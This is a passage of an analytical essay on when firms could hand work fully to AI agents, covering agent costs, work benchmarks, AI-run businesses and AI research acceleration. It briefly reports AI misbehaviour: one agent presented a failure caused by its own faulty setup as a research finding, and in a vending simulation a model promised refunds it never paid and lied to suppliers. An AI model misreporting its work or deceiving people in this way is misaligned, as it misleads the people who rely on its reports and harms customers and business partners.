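The formulas hold c fixed, but an agent's hourly cost may rise as it attempts longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined a METR chart of how several models' time horizons grew with spending per task. To get an hourly cost, he divided the spending needed to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon in human hours. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour for both short and long tasks. Each model had a time horizon at which its hourly cost was lowest. Beyond that point, further spending extended the horizon less and less, until it almost stopped growing.

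At their cheapest points, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). They cost far more near the limit of their ability, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate, and would still fail half the time.

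Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses would fall further behind METR's trend. But he had few models to compare, and METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older o1. Ord therefore warned against relying heavily on the finding that some agents cost more than people.

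A later reanalysis of METR's data found a larger problem with Ord's calculation, which overstates the hourly cost. It divides a spending limit by the model's 50% time horizon, but the limit has to be high enough to pay for much longer tasks, because successes on those tasks partly determine the horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. For recent leading models, successful runs near the 50% time horizon cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share had not risen as the models improved.

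The 3% figure may be too low for ordinary work, because agents tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks of any given length. The reanalysis is still better evidence about the trend, because it uses more models and the costs of actual runs. If c is 3% of w and checking is free, agents break even at about five times their 50% time horizon. At the $350 Ord calculated for o3, they would never break even.

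### A given ability gets cheaper quickly

Epoch AI researchers Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. They looked at the lowest cost of reaching various scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, a version of o3 scored 75% on a test of doctoral-level science at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

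The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

The best models can still become more expensive, because which models are best keeps changing. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took first place on an earlier version of the same index but cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more*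 (2026). The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points to reasoning models, which often give better answers when they reason for longer. Buyers who want the best available result can therefore always spend more, even though matching last year's best costs much less.

Other estimates of the fall are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from the list prices of models of all abilities, not just the cheapest at each score. Adjusted for ability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu could not establish that the price of completed tasks fell. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate, because the token counts came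 from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered too few of the cheapest models to test it.

How long cost could delay a handover depends heavily on the assumed rate of price decline. Ord puts o3's cost at $350 an hour, which is probably too high. At its time horizon the agent needs two attempts on average, so if checking is free, it reaches parity with a $120-an-hour engineer when its cost falls to $60 an hour. That would take about five months at Epoch AI's initial rate, or about three and a half years if prices fell by only 40% a year. Waiting for 99% success instead of 50% would take about 22 months under a constant hazard. Price would therefore delay a handover less than reliability if real work follows Epoch AI's trend, but could delay it more if real work follows Zhu's.

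### What the best models cost in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model on the Intelligence Index, cost an average of $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It was the most expensive of the 73 models compared. The current version of the index, introduced in October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some tasks are single exam questions, and others are pieces of work such as writing a change to a program that its maintainers would accept.

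The index doesn't measure how long its tasks take people, so nobody can calculate w/c from these figures. But $26.54 buys about 53 minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, or 13 minutes of a $120-an-hour engineer's. Fable 5.2 therefore saves a firm a lot of money if it replaces an afternoon of an engineer's work, but it is far too expensive for answering an email about a cracked brake lever.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and finance, and deliberately leaves out others, such as real estate. A seller of bicycle parts would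 probably use a cheap model for most work and pay for an expensive one when a supplier threatened to sue. Its costs would then depend much more on the falling price of older capabilities than on the price of the newest ones.

### Parity and the last employees

When an agent can do a task for the same cost as an employee, a firm has a good reason to give the task to the agent. Deciding whether to replace every employee is a different calculation, because the firm could keep a few people for the work agents do badly.

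The retailer's staff work 40,000 hours a year. Suppose 32,000 hours are routine, agents succeed at 95% of that work, and software catches the failures at no cost. The other 8,000 hours need judgment, such as negotiating with suppliers and deciding which parts are safe to sell. Agents cost $7.50 per hour of the staff's work, which matches the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for the whole shop. In the mixed arrangement, employees redo the routine work that agents get wrong and do all the work that needs judgment. If the shop uses only agents, they retry the routine work they get wrong.

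| Arrangement | Cost of staff | Cost of agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $1,200,000 | None | $1,200,000 |
| Mixed | $288,000 | $240,000 | $528,000 |
| Agents only | None | $313,000 | $313,000 |

The mixed arrangement needs about five employees and saves $672,000 a year. Letting those five go would save another $215,000. With a margin of 35 cents on each dollar of sales, that is worth doing only if sales fall by less than about 6%. In the earlier comparison between 20 employees and none, sales could fall by up to 26% before replacing everyone stopped being worthwhile, because that comparison left out the option of keeping some employees. Agents therefore have to be much better to replace the last five employees than to look cheaper than the whole staff, and those five do the work that is hardest for agents.

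Some of the expense and delay of employing people remains until the last employee leaves. The retailer needs an office and a payroll almost as much for five employees as for 20, and agents that work through the night may have to wait until morning for an employee's answer. If closing the office saved another $150,000 a year, the owner could accept a 10% fall in sales. The owner therefore has a reason to let the remaining five go together.

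A lower price for agents would have less effect on whether those five keep their jobs. If agents were free, letting the five go would save $288,000 a year instead of $215,000, and the owner could accept a fall in sales of up to about 8% instead of 6%.

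## How agents have done at real jobs and in running businesses

Most AI tests leave out the kind of work done by the five people the bicycle-parts retailer would keep longest, because no program can score it. A few organisations have tried agents on such work, either by giving them employees' assignments or by putting them in charge of a small business. Agents now do a growing minority of the assignments to a professional standard, but the real businesses they run still depend on people for approvals or physical work.

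### Epoch AI's own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of early 2026 three tasks that people at Epoch had done, most of them close to his own work. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a second, larger attempt, in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of new research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one try at each task with no human help. Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

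In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it. An average score can rise a long way before much of the work is usable. For example, suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each. With a 65% chance, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. That rises to 35% of the time with a 90% chance, and 82% with a 98% chance. Real requirements aren't equally hard, though, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earned many of their points on easy ones.

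The models did best at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. In one open-ended task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The false finding is more serious than the low limit, which is an ordinary mistake, because a reader who trusted the report would have no reason to look for that mistake. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

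Epoch removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. That success rate was enough, presumably because a person can see at a glance whether a simple chart is right. The 65% average therefore excludes work Epoch has already begun to hand over to agents. If Epoch keeps dropping such tasks, the average could stay flat while agents do more and more of the office's work.

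In November Epoch tested newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were then first and second on Epoch's index of general ability.

Epoch's rules are harsh in denying the models the comments and second chance that a new designer would get after submitting a crowded chart. An agent working under an experienced employee would therefore do better than these scores suggest, but it would not have that help under full AI operation.

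### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. For the index, 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork supplied projects they had completed, of which 240 met its standards. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D models, sound editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal.

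The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the rate had reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score represents only about three dozen projects, so sampling error would be nearly five percentage points either way.

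Better working conditions probably account for some of the rise. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project, while the limit in July was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until the critic found no more faults or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because the working agents rarely found fault with their own output.

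Even at the best score, an agent's attempt can cost more than it is worth. With a 15.8% chance of success, an attempt is worth at most about $32 for the median project and $100 for one at the average price, assuming the chance of success doesn't depend on price and checking the work is free. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on an attempt.

People would still need to check the work, because agents are poor at checking it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened each project in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept it. The judge was about right on the older models used to set it up. On two newer models, it reported success rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, while human evaluators found 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but it isn't accurate enough to decide what to send to a client.

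One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why agents' work can be hard to judge. A client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from that model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, then made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of from the model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice that the picture doesn't come from it.

The index's results also bear on whether the time horizon is a useful threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, so METR's curve would predict success on roughly half of 11.5-hour projects. But the model's automation rate on the index was 4.2%. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so the longest projects don't explain the low rate. Current models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music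 or testing a real-time game by playing it, while agents finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

The index probably understates how well agents would do the bicycle-parts retailer's office work, because it includes projects the shop would rarely need, such as making a 3D model of a bathroom. It also leaves out some of the shop's most important jobs. Scale AI excluded projects that involve dealing directly with clients, which rules out customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, which rules out buying next season's stock.

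### Why GDPval gives much higher scores

The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval come from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model's best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%.

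Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Many Remote Labor Index projects involve video, sound or 3D design, where an agent must operate graphical programs and notice how the result looks or sounds. GDPval also gives the model its instructions and files at the start, whereas Epoch's tasks require it to find out what the organisation knows and wants. A model can therefore do well on GDPval and still do poorly in a real job.

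The tests also measure success differently. In GDPval, a model gets credit when an expert thinks its work is at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index also judges work from the client's point of view, so a missing file or corrupt video can make an otherwise good project fail. Epoch's score gives credit for each requirement met, so its 65% can't be compared with the 70.9% or 15.8% from the other tests. A firm deciding whether to remove the people who check the work needs to know how often the whole job is acceptable, and the Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring that.

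Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to track the newest models, but covering ordinary occupations is an advantage when judging when ordinary firms could hand work over to AI. Most of the retailer's bookkeeping, catalogue writing and correspondence is closer to GDPval's tasks than to chip design.

### A day at a simulated office

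Two tests simulate the rest of the company to capture what single assignments leave out. ORGWorld gives agents a nine-hour working day in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

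Fable 5.2's 69.6% success rate per day is roughly what METR's time-horizon curve would predict. If a day counts as a nine-hour task, the curve gives a model with a 40-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.8 about a 77% chance of completing it. So task length may predict success better in routine office work than in freelance design. But if the days are independent, a 69.6% chance of success each day gives only a 16% chance of succeeding five days in a row.

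The other test, described in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, gives an agent a request that a company's operations staff might receive, such as one involving customer records, emails and spreadsheets. It scores only the data the agent leaves behind, so an agent gets no credit for just claiming to have finished. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score in human resources, one of six business areas, with 43%. In at least one other area, the runner-up scored 60%.

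### Skyfall's three businesses

Tests of separate tasks can't show whether agents notice that two parts of a firm are working against each other. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, decided to find out by buying companies. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) describes Skyfall's July 2026 plan to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business. AI would run pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and people would gradually do less. Stanciuc adds that Skyfall aimed to double the firm's revenue within six months. It was looking for companies run by their owners or a handful of staff, and any staff would receive a "generous departure package".

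By November Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and put them under the control of Steve-001, a network of specialised agents. Steve-001 uses a simulation of each business, written in code, to predict the effects of possible actions. It might predict, for example, that a cheap advertisement will attract many visitors but few buyers. It then compares its predictions with what happens and revises the simulation.

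A human owner sets the goals and the limits. Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the type of decision, the amount of money and the effect on customers against the owner's rules and rules learned over time. It then allows the action, with or without notifying the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. In an example from Skyfall AI's announcement, Steve could refund up to $30 by itself, but a larger refund would need the owner's approval.

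The first business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%. The second business's revenue was still 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it, although Skyfall says revenue had stabilised after five years of decline. Steve had been running the third for only a week.

These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that agents run businesses better than people do. They come from Skyfall, which is promoting Steve. Its announcement gives growth rates but not revenue in dollars or the cost of running the agents, so the first business could have grown and still lost money. High percentage growth is also easier from a small base. A service with 20 customers would grow by about the same percentage if it gained 26 more. Any new owner might also have raised revenue by improving a neglected product or advertising it. To measure Steve's contribution, Skyfall would need to compare these businesses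 with similar ones that it bought and left to human managers.

Steve had run the first two businesses for just over two months, far less than the year a fair removal test would need. The reported growth covers a quarter, so some of it may have come before Steve took over.

During an update to one business's website, a growth agent assigned the job of publishing the changes to an engineering agent, which sent it back. The agents kept passing the job back and forth because neither took responsibility and one of them lacked the access needed to publish. In a small human firm, one of the two would probably have gone to talk to the other. Steve eventually rewrote its own rules so that a coordinating agent steps in when others disagree. This change may prevent the loop, but it doesn't by itself give an agent the access it lacked.

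Small digital businesses are about the easiest case for full AI operation, except perhaps AI developers. Their product is software, their customers pay online, and they have no physical stock or equipment to manage. Skyfall's founders practised on something even simpler, a theme-park simulation like RollerCoaster Tycoon. InternetUA's *У США хочуть довірити ШІ керування реальною компанією* (2026) reports that one founder, Sam Pasupalak, told Forbes that AI's success in the game had given the company confidence, and that it might automate businesses worth tens of millions of dollars the following year. But when Skyfall published its own simulator in late 2025, human players ran the park several times better than the leading language-model agents.

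Skyfall now plans to spend $2 million on five more startups, which it says Steve will run "completely autonomously". In the same announcement, Skyfall says that a human owner still makes the critical decisions.

### Shops and vending machines

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, had a Claude model run a small snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that the agent passed up an offer of $100 for drinks worth about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts.

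Later versions did much better. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models, with proper customer and stock records, had almost eliminated the weeks in which the shop sold at a loss. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. Both agents also supported an employee's proposal to fix a price for onions months in advance, until another employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

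Most of the improvement therefore came without anyone showing that the agent could do longer tasks. Looking up the wholesale price before quoting a price takes a few minutes, and the experimenters got the agent to do it routinely. Many firms already have written procedures that would get their agents to make similar checks.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine and its finances without human help. The second version lasts a simulated year and starts the agent with $500. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, more than any earlier model. The model promised customers refunds that it didn't pay and lied to suppliers about competing offers. The score is the final bank balance, so a lie that saves money raises the score. These methods would have caused trouble for a real firm, whose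 customers could complain to their banks or a regulator.

In July 2026, the Listen agent had to work with the outside world as it was, and it needed people to open accounts for it and approve its spending.

The table places these cases in the four stages of handover.

| Business | What people still did | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Skyfall's three firms | Set goals and limits, approved the most important decisions | Exception handling |
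| Anthropic's office shop | Filled shelves, stepped in when something went wrong | Exception handling, with human labour |
| Listen agent | Opened accounts, approved spending | Reviewed work, at least for spending |
| Vending-Bench | Nothing | Full AI operation, but only in a simulation |

None of the real businesses would pass the removal test. Skyfall's might come close if the owner's approvals are a formality. Skyfall could test this by recording how often the owner refuses a request and what each refused action would have cost. Andon Labs has also put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, but a café can't reach the last stage without robots to make the coffee.

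### Which failures a longer time horizon would cure

The failures have four main causes, and some cases have more than one.

| Cause | Examples | Would a longer time horizon help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Corrupt files, crude 3D models, unfinished videos | With unfinished work, probably |
| Missing access or legal standing | Steve's agent without permission to publish, Listen's accounts | No |
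| Poor coordination | A job passed back and forth, a lenient AI chief executive | A little |
| Poor judgment | A faulty experiment reported as a finding, sales below cost | Not by itself |

Scale AI's analysis of failed freelance projects gives a rough upper limit on how much a longer time horizon alone could help agents. Among the first agents' failures, 45.6% involved poor quality, 35.7% incomplete work, 17.6% technical faults such as corrupt files, and 14.8% inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between drawings. Some projects failed in more than one way. Incomplete work is the problem most likely to disappear as agents learn to work for longer. If a longer time horizon had eliminated all incomplete work but fixed nothing else, the best automation rate at the time would have risen from 2.5% to at most 37%. The true figure would be lower, because some of the incomplete projects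 were also of poor quality.

Owners partly control what their agents can access. The retailer could let its agents publish changes to the website immediately. It can't make a bank accept an agent as an account holder, but a person can open an account once in the firm's name and let the agents use it. Under the removal test, people who opened Listen's accounts and then left would not count against full AI operation, because the accounts would still be there. People who approve each payment would count against it, because spending would stop if they left. The recurring approval therefore keeps such a firm from full AI operation, and an owner can drop it at any time but may have good reason to keep it.

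A longer time horizon could indirectly help with coordination, since an agent that can do a whole job has less need to pass parts of it to others. If one of Steve's agents had handled the entire website update, it would not have had to send the work to a second agent, though it would still have needed permission to publish. Adding managers has limits. In Anthropic's shop, for example, the shopkeeper and the chief executive were both Claude models and tended to make the same mistakes.

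Failures of judgment are the hardest to connect with task length. The agent that sold metal cubes at a loss only had to compare two prices, and GPT-6 Astra only had to check why so many runs had returned nothing. More practice on long software projects might teach agents to make such checks, but in METR's own tests, models were much weaker at work that needs judgment, even as their time horizons grew. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest Claude "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, a standard that leaves out most actual jobs. He finds that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a checking agent to catch.

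Reports of failure probably understate the share due to poor judgment, because bad decisions are harder to notice than other failures. Two agents passing a job back and forth leave a record that anyone can find, and a payment stops until somebody approves it. If an agent running the retailer chose the wrong tyres for spring, sales would fall, and the owner might attribute the drop to the weather.

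## Whether capability or adoption holds firms back

An owner may still approve every payment because the agent gets some of them wrong, or because nobody has revisited the rule since the agent improved. An outsider cannot tell which from the approvals alone, but the two causes imply different dates for full AI operation. If the agents' ability is the main limit, firms will hand over more work when better agents arrive. If the limit is adoption, firms could hand over much more today, and better agents will change little until firms update their practices.

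### Two thought experiments

Suppose AI developers stopped improving their models tonight, and firms had ten years to get used to the current ones. Any extra work firms handed over would be work that today's agents can already do. Now suppose instead that every organisational obstacle vanished tonight, so that no law required a human signature, no manager feared for a job, and every agent had the access and records it needed. Firms would then hand over the work that only those obstacles had held back.

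The experiments can give different results. A legal ban might outlast ten years of waiting, so only the second experiment would show what work the ban blocks. But ten years would give a firm time to learn things it couldn't learn overnight, such as which warranty claims its agents get wrong and how they handle a supplier's bankruptcy.

The invented figures below apply both experiments to the bicycle-parts retailer, whose 20 jobs amount to 40,000 hours of work a year.

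| Function | Hours of work a year | Handed over now | If obstacles vanish tonight | If ability freezes for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 14,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 | 13,000 |
| Marketing | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Buying and pricing | 6,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Website | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Bookkeeping | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Dealing with the warehouse | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
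| Managing director | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40,000 | 11,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |

On these figures, obstacles to adoption keep agents from taking over most of the bookkeeping, while limited ability keeps them from taking over most of the buying. Measured in hours, adoption looks like the main constraint, because removing the obstacles to it would more than double the work handed over. But neither experiment produces full AI operation. Even after ten years, 10,000 hours of work would remain, enough for five people, and only better agents could take it over. People who disagree about which constraint matters more are sometimes considering different parts of the work.

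What holds a firm back can also change over time. If agents became good enough at buying in 2028 but the owner took three more years to trust them, limited capability would keep the firm from handing over its buying until 2028, and slow adoption would do so from then until 2031.

### AI developers and their own agents

Nobody can run the second experiment, but the situation of AI developers comes close to it. They get the newest models first, their staff understand them, and competition pushes them to move quickly, yet they still employ researchers. Epoch AI, which studies AI, found that no model's work on its office tasks met its standard for employees.

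The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks holding some 15 interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team's estimate of a twofold speed-up, plausibly 1.3 to 3, covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

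The main measurement, an index of test scores, has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can examine the index but have to trust METR's judgment about why it sped up.

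Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

She treats a model's ability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it. Let g be the growth rate of training compute and m the growth rate of efficiency before AI helped much. If overall progress doubles while g stays the same, efficiency has to grow at a new rate m′, where

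g + m′ = 2(g + m)

so m′/m = 2 + g/m. If compute and efficiency used to grow equally fast, efficiency now has to grow three times as fast. If efficiency used to grow twice as fast as compute, the answer is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so discoveries grow with the square root of each. Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

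This estimate depends heavily on its starting value because of the squaring. With METR's 1.4 instead of 2, and equal earlier growth in compute and efficiency, m′/m is 1.8 and the labour factor is about 3, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also points out that some of the faster progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from extra effort. A tenfold effect is possible, but METR's public evidence is also compatible with a much smaller one.

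Other measurements suggest a smaller but still large effect. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

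METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small randomised trial that doesn't rely on counting lines of code. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial compares two AI models on one well-defined task, so it doesn't measure the full effect of having AI.

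### Faster researchers are still researchers

Cotra compares the tenfold effect to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside it. The bubble still contains researchers, because uplift is measured by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Full AI operation depends instead on what the AI can do alone.

For example, if AI instantly did 90% of a researcher's work and the other 10% took as long as before, the researcher would work ten times as fast. If AI then took over half of what was left, the researcher would work 20 times as fast. But if the remaining 5% included deciding what to study, research would still stop when the researcher left. Uplift can keep growing for years without AI even reaching adequacy, so it is a poor guide to the date of handover.

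Anthropic seems to be in roughly this position. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Newer data could soon change that assessment. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but still places it in the future.

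This is good evidence that capability holds back full AI operation of a research company. It is weaker evidence about a shop, because AI research is more open-ended than most shop work and an AI developer has reason to keep its people for longer. Suppose such a company spends $9 billion a year on computing and $1 billion on researchers (again, invented figures). Replacing all the researchers with agents would save at most a tenth of the budget, even if the agents were free, so it would not be worthwhile if progress slowed by more than a tenth. The retailer, in the first comparison between its whole staff and agents, could afford to lose 26% of its sales.

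AI developers also face obstacles. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. A company that took this seriously might keep people in charge of research that its agents could do alone. So far, the simpler explanation for why people are still in charge is METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions by itself.

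### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet. The three place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions. Unlike the second group, they want to remove many of the obstacles.

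Their main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so patients will benefit sooner only if testing also gets faster. This is a sound argument about the effects of AI, but it is less relevant to handover. Full AI operation could come early even if the benefits of AI come slowly, since agents could run an entire drug company and still wait six years for a trial to finish, as human managers do now.

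Some of Kapoor and colleagues' own evidence suggests that capability holds firms back. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers, and no organisational change would have made those papers acceptable. Their argument that adoption holds firms back is strongest for work that agents already do well, and the best way to test it there is to go through a real company job by job.

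### A company of 99 people

In Educating Silicon's *Capability is Half the Constraint*, the former head of a startup called Pointy makes an estimate for the company, which had 99 positions. The estimate assumes 2028 AI that developers have trained on most economically valuable kinds of work.

| Function | Posts then | Posts with the AI of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and email sales | 50 | 50, or possibly none |
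| Engineering | 12 | 11 |
| Data cleaning | 10 | 0 |
| Customer support | 8 | 2 |
| Marketing | 5 | 4 |
| Partnerships and large customers | 4 | 4 |
| Leadership | 3 | 3 |
| Product design | 2 | 2 |
| Assembly and dispatch | 2 | 2 |
| Finance, personnel and office management | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 99 | 79, or possibly 29 |

AI would remove 20 jobs, or a fifth of the staff. If it could also do the selling, it would remove 70, or about 70%. Either way, the company would be far from full AI operation.

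Few of the 79 people would be kept on because of limits in how well AI can think. Whether the 50 salespeople are needed depends on whether shopkeepers will take a call from a machine. Another eight people, in partnerships, personnel and leadership, stay mainly because people want to deal with people. The 11 engineers stay because the company has always had more for them to build than they could manage, so AI would let the same team build more. The two product designers are the only ones who clearly stay because AI lacks the taste and creative insight for the job. Two people in assembly and one field technician stay because their work is physical.

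This supports the adoption case but also shows that "adoption" covers very different things. The head of the company could not have removed the main obstacle by reorganising, because it lay with the customers. The engineers are not an obstacle, since a firm that uses AI to do more work might keep all its staff even with excellent agents and no reluctance to use them.

The author expects AI to handle almost all written customer support questions within two years, but these made up only about a quarter of the support work. Most of the rest was phone calls to customers with faulty devices. The author thinks that paying a person to make these calls could be justified if AI would solve even a slightly smaller share of the problems.

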